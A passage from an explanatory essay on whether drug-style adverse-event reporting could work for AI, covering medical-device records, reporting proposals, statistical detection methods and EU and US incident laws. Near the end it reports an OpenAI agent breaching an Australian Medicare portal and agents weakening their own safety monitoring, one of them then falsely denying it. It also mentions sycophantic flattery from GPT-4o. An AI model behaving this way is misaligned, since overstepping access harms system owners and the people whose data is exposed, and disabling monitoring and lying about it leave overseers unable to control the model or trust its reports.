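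The first strong warning came from a trial published in November 2000, in which heart attacks were about four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not test this claim. The FDA did not add the findings to the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo.

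The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The figure is uncertain because they applied risks measured in trials to everyone who took the drug. Regulators already had a signal in 2000 and took almost four years to resolve it, so the delay was not due to a lack of reports.

### The record for AI-enabled medical devices

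AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke, are the closest existing test of how this system works for AI, although most have a much narrower purpose than a chatbot. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the devices cleared in the US by December 2025 had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. With so little evidence from before approval, monitoring afterwards matters more.

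Babic and colleagues found only 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table total 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none.

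This doesn't mean the two products are the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may simply report more carefully, and many of the reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

The reports are often poor. None recorded where the event took place, which matters especially for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. A date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 21.9% for devices in general. In both reports classified as deaths, the family did not attribute the death to the device.

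A more basic problem is that some AI failures can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of a disease may not have it. The failure appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses, and MAUDE has no category for it.

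Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combined MAUDE with field safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 826 appeared in neither source. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 with no report or notice. The researchers matched records by product name, so they may have missed some, and companies can find faults through their own tests. Still, a lack of reports or notices is poor evidence that a device is working well.

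Ren and colleagues coded the problems and found that the most common type among recalled devices was use the manufacturer had not intended (12 devices), followed by software faults (11). A test of the software alone would probably miss problems caused by unintended use.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total, 43.4% of them within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, though this doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and adverse events than comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be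 safer, or people may be worse at noticing when these devices fail.

*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that 62 of 692 public FDA summaries, or 9%, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. This figure is often repeated as the claim that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a surveillance plan, as in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). A company can have a plan without such a study, or leave the plan out of the summary. The 9% is therefore good evidence of how little the public can learn about monitoring, but it may understate how much monitoring companies do.

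### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has begun to look beyond individual reports. In September 2025, it asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how hospitals and companies measure AI devices in real use and detect declines in performance. Performance can fall when patients, equipment or clinical practice change, even if the software stays the same. The agency noted that developers evaluate many AI devices with past data or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

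In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after approval among other topics (FDA, 2026). Many such devices rely on another company's general model, so manufacturers may have to monitor that model as well as their own, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled* (2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, as Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

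The most practical step so far is a project between the FDA and ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate these devices in use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

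## Whether medical surveillance would work for AI models

Medical surveillance relies on a product that stays the same, agreement on what counts as harm, and people who can recognise that harm. It also needs a count of users, a way to judge whether the product caused the harm, and a regulator that can act. Some of these are missing for AI models, although one or two would work better for AI than they do for drugs.

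*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting "a critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) compares 11 reporting systems from fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. In it, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that AI needs a reporting system too, because companies know far more than regulators about the risks of their products. Supporters of such reporting disagree mainly about what people should have to report, and to whom.

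### A product that can change overnight

A drug's contents normally stay the same, so analysts can combine reports from different months. But an AI company can change a model overnight without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If a company updates a chatbot every six weeks, a year of reports covers about nine versions.

Recording the model's version in incident reports would help. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents includes fields for software versions and batch numbers. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that much of a model's capability now comes from how a company deploys it, including the tools and memory the model has and how much computing it uses for each answer. Two people using the same version may therefore have quite different products. Users can't see most of these settings, so the company would have to attach them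 to each report automatically.

Regular retesting could also catch unannounced changes to a model. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes this for AI medical devices, using existing test data. A fixed benchmark suits this purpose because a sudden change in the score suggests that the model has changed, even if the score is a poor measure of usefulness. Retesting would still miss any change that the benchmark doesn't measure.

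Software is easier to recall than drugs, because a company can withdraw a faulty version from every user within hours, while a recalled drug may sit in people's cupboards for years.

### What would count as an adverse event

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official bodies and researchers define an AI incident differently. The OECD counts only events that led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. There is also no agreement on whether one fault that affects a thousand users is one incident or a thousand. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that general-purpose models make this harder because people use them in so many fields that the harms and the victims vary widely.

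The existing databases are therefore a poor substitute for medical surveillance. The OECD's monitor has gathered over 17,000 incidents from international news, while the AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports, according to Rowe and colleagues. The difference reflects how they collect cases more than how often AI does harm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of that database's incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

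A bigger problem is that most entries are news events involving any kind of AI system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. It describes misuse but doesn't help estimate how often the software identifies the wrong person.

Adverse events are much easier to define for a product with a single purpose. For an AI medical scribe, they could include a note that lists a drug nobody mentioned. No short list would work for a general chatbot, so Gailmard and colleagues would start with severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Companies would have to report these, while anyone could report milder harms voluntarily. The researchers warn that broader criteria would bury the serious cases.

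Dixon and Frase, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, would require companies to report all incidents and near misses. One argument for this is that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Most of the failures that interviews and diaries uncover fit this description. Starting with severe events is still more practical, but only if somebody also reads the voluntary reports.

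*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, with enough reports in each category to protect people's privacy. This would make reports easy to count, but a new type of failure would end up under an old label.

### Who would notice, and who has the count

Users often can't see that an AI system has failed them, whereas a patient with a rash can see it, even if they may not know what caused it. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can tell that something reportable has happened. Even people who notice odd behaviour may be unsure whether it counts as harm until they compare experiences with others, as in the study by DeVos and colleagues.

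Doctors and pharmacists partly solve this problem for drugs because they see many patients. No profession has that role for AI, but some people see many of its results. A housing adviser who reads letters from five tenants in a month, none of which gives a date for a repair, could spot a pattern that none of the tenants could. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from users' friends and relatives, which matters when a user has lost touch with reality. But Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report problems.

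The number of uses, which is the denominator of a reporting rate, is technically easier to count for AI than for drugs because companies log every use. Suppose people report 300 wrong medicine doses from a chatbot in a month when it had 600 million conversations. That is one report for every two million conversations. If only three million of those conversations were about doses, the rate among them is one in 10,000. The second rate is far more useful, so Gailmard and colleagues ask for counts by type of prompt as well as totals.

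Companies could produce such counts with tools like Anthropic's Clio without showing anyone a conversation, but they have no duty to publish the counts. The resulting rates would also be minimums because of under-reporting.

### Judging the cause

In one way, cause is easier to judge for AI than for drugs, because investigators can rerun the same prompt as often as they like. They may need many runs, because models don't always give the same answer. If a model makes an error 2% of the time, a single rerun probably won't show it, but 100 reruns have an 87% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.98^100).

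Rerunning a conversation only works if investigators have the full conversation, including any memory of earlier chats, and the company still has that version of the model. For agents, they also need logs of what the agent did and which tools it could use. A rerun also can't show what happened to the person afterwards. It might prove that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but investigators would need medical evidence to show that the dose caused the illness.

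Reporting forms handle this uncertainty differently. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Commission's form first asks only for the likely cause and leaves the full explanation to a final report, whereas the OECD's form asks about detailed categories such as overreliance and human error from the start. The Commission's approach suits ordinary users better because they can describe what they saw but can't diagnose a fault in the training data.

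### Who could act on a signal

Gailmard and colleagues note that US regulators already have powers over some AI products. The FDA can act on a medical device, and the road safety agency can act on a car. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports to these existing systems where possible, to avoid duplication and use the expertise already there. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead stresses that reports should go to an independent body.

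Under either arrangement, it is unclear who would act on a pattern of bad answers from a general chatbot, which may give medical advice in one conversation and write a tenancy letter in the next. Money is another obstacle. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. A budget and an investment aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests how hard it would be for the agency to check a company's account of its own product.

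### Aggregated individual reporting

The fullest proposal for AI is aggregated individual reporting, which Dai and colleagues revised in June 2026. It has three components:

- People affected by one particular AI system report specific bad experiences with it.
- An administrator combines these reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
- When the reports show certain patterns, the administrator acts, for example by withdrawing a version of the model.

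A thumbs-down button provides only the first component. Clio looks for patterns, but it searches all conversations rather than those people have chosen to report. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme with all three components for an AI system in mainstream use.

The choice of administrator affects what a scheme can find and what it can do about it.

| Administrator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
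|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when each update went out and can change the model | Can ignore or hide the results |
| An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital | Can change its own rules and press the supplier for a fix | Sees only its own users |
| An outside body, such as a regulator or charity | Can apply legal or public pressure | Knows little beyond what the reports contain |

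Outside schemes have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about recommended videos they regretted watching. The reports showed that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English, but YouTube never disclosed whether it changed anything in response. FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, did influence legislation. Many other audits depend on grants and stop when the money runs out.

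Dai and colleagues also distinguish detecting patterns from handling individual complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This can help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found worrying trends in them. By contrast, analysts for VAERS, the US vaccine database, look for patterns and don't try to resolve each case.

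If the tenant complained about her letter, a company that handled complaints well might send her a better one, but thousands of other tenants would go on getting letters without a date. A scheme that only looked for patterns might fix the fault for them without helping her, which would give her little reason to report anything. There is no obvious reason why an AI company couldn't both resolve individual complaints and look for patterns.

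Dai and colleagues suspect that having no way to combine reports has already mattered. Posts on X about GPT-4o's flattery spread widely, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit users' accounts of chatbots feeding relatives' delusions got no comparable response at the time. Likes and reposts may have served as a crude count of complaints about the flattery. But Dai and colleagues recognise that the flattery was also easier to fix than the delusions, because OpenAI could go back to the previous version.

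Organised campaigns could also flood a scheme with false reports, or too few people might use it. Dai and colleagues reply that only a working scheme can show how serious these problems are. That is fair, but it supports a trial rather than a legal requirement.

### Finding a harmed group from reports alone

Reports can sometimes reveal that a system treats one group worse than others, even when nobody knows how many failures went unreported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

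Suppose people who write in Spanish make up 20% of a chatbot's users but 35% of those who report a wrong answer. They are over-represented by a factor of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. This could mean that they get more wrong answers, or that they are more inclined to report them. The two explanations combine as follows:

over-representation = relative risk of failure × relative reporting rate

The relative reporting rate is the number of reports per failure in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. Analysts can't calculate it from the reports, so they have to assume an upper limit. If Spanish speakers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per failure as the average user, their risk of a wrong answer is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

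If the limit is wrong, the conclusion may be too. A group with twice the average risk could also file half as many reports per failure. Its share of reports would then equal its share of users (2 × 0.5 = 1), and the method would miss the higher risk. This is a danger for groups such as the dialect speakers who blamed themselves when voice software misunderstood them.

Analysts also want to check for a pattern after every report, but an ordinary significance test would raise a false alarm if repeated often enough. One of the methods that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that the group is not over-represented.

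Suppose the analyst wants evidence that Spanish speakers' true share of reports is above 35%. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1. With a moderate bet, each report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the stake by 1.325, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If the true share is exactly 35%, the bets break even on average:

0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1

If the true share is 50%, the stake tends to grow by about 4.5% per report. The analyst raises an alarm when the stake passes a threshold, which is the number of groups monitored divided by the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is 29 / 0.1 = 290, which the stake would reach after roughly 127 reports. The actual method also adjusts bet sizes as reports arrive.

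Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran this test on past vaccine reports, though they already knew which reaction to look for. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 for myocarditis on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports and three months before the FDA's warning.

Their second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019. Nobody had collected complaints about these applications, so the researchers simulated some. When they looked for groups over-represented by a factor of at least 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on who was most likely to complain. The groups it flagged first really were at least 1.65 times as likely as the average applicant to be refused a loan despite having healthy finances. With a factor of 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

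The simulations also show how easily the assumption about reporting can fail. Even in the most favourable one, a group filed 1.4 times as many reports per refusal as the average, above the limit of 1.25 in the Spanish example. In the least favourable, the highest ratio was 2.7, which would more than explain an over-representation of 1.75 without any extra risk.

For a chatbot, the method also requires the analyst to know each group's share of all users, which is harder. A company can estimate this for languages and countries, but it usually doesn't know which users have a disability or speak a minority dialect.

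### Flaw disclosure and confidential reports

Researchers who go looking for flaws need a different kind of system. Now they can either email the developer, who may do nothing, or post about the flaw on social media and embarrass the company. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises three changes that Longpre and colleagues recommend. First, researchers would file a standard report with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw. Second, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Third, a central office would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

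This approach comes from cybersecurity, where one well-documented flaw is reason enough to act. It should therefore be good at finding problems, but it can't measure how often users run into them. It also relies on people with the skill and time to reproduce what they found, which rules out most ordinary users.

Aviation offers another example. In the US, pilots and other aviation staff can confidentially report near misses to a system that NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Reporting protects them from civil liability and from FAA penalties, including licence suspension, and others can learn from the anonymised reports. An EU regulation combines voluntary and compulsory reporting, and requires authorities to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests similar protection for companies that report under the EU's AI Act.

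Near-miss reports have an advantage over medical ones because nobody has to be hurt first. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system of this kind for AI. Its confidentiality would suit engineers who stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, since they may fear for their jobs or their employer's reputation. It would help the tenant much less, who has done nothing that anyone could punish. Confidentiality can also hurt users, because they can't avoid a faulty product if the published reports don't name it.

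Gailmard and colleagues would protect any company that reports promptly and honestly, unless it was wilfully negligent. Without that exception, a company could release a product it knew to be dangerous and escape the consequences by reporting the first injury.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to medical surveillance. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The report is due as soon as the provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024).

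California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the New York law's deadline and start date.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
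| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for infrastructure | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None listed |
| In force | See below | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's four kinds of incident are far from everyday failures. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk. The second is death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and the third is death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

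In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act and postponed two of its start dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers duties in Chapter III of the Act, which doesn't include Articles 72 and 73. But Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also connects monitoring and incident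 reporting with a grace period. The Commission still has to publish guidance on monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

None of the three laws sets up a system for ordinary users to report everyday failures like the tenant's letter. Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to an authority, but only about a breach of the Act. California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but few of them will ever witness one. A provider could collect users' reports to meet its duties under Article 72, but the reports would stay with the company.

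### Two tests from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Even if all three laws had been fully in force, they probably wouldn't have required a report, however short their deadlines. The breach happened outside the EU, and its effects were too minor to meet California's or New York's definition of a reportable incident, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a risk of catastrophe.

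User reports would not have helped, because a patient can't tell that an agent has entered a government database. Data breach laws are a better precedent than drug safety rules. The EU's data protection law, for instance, gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. When an agent enters someone else's system, the most useful rule would be a duty to tell the system's owner promptly, however small the damage.

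OpenAI has also published cases of its agents misbehaving, 19 of them by 16 October, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). These cases are valuable for discovery because outsiders would have had little chance of finding them. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and without a count of the tasks its agents carried out, the 19 cases can't show whether misbehaviour is common. The concentration in May and June might mean that the agents improved afterwards, or that OpenAI hadn't finished investigating later cases.

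Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). That case is much closer to the deception in California's definition. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the agent used deception to weaken the monitoring or only lied about it later, and on whether the case showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, so the company has to make the first judgement about an event it doesn't fully understand.

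### What could start now

Organisations that buy AI systems could begin surveillance without any new law. A hospital or city council can count how often its staff use a system, save the outputs, ask an expert to check a random sample, and stop using the system if the results are bad. These steps cover most of what medical surveillance needs, for one product in one place. The hospital system that collected doctors' comments on the AI scribe Abridge already had those reports and a count of encounters, but not the expert check.

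Developers could attach the model version and settings to each report, protect good-faith researchers, and announce in advance which patterns would lead them to withdraw a model. These steps are currently voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could drop them.

Outsiders can't work out failure rates for a public chatbot until companies disclose how many conversations each version has had, and on what subjects. Independent reviewers would also need a random sample of conversations to find the failures that nobody reports. Users would have to agree to this, and removing their names may not protect their privacy, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. Companies would need to keep old versions long enough for investigators to rerun them.

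The largest gap is in legal powers. A regulator would need the authority to demand these records for a general chatbot and to order a fix when the evidence was strong enough. If a thousand tenants reported that a chatbot's letters didn't name a date, a medical regulator would have no reason to step in, and the new laws on catastrophic risk wouldn't apply.
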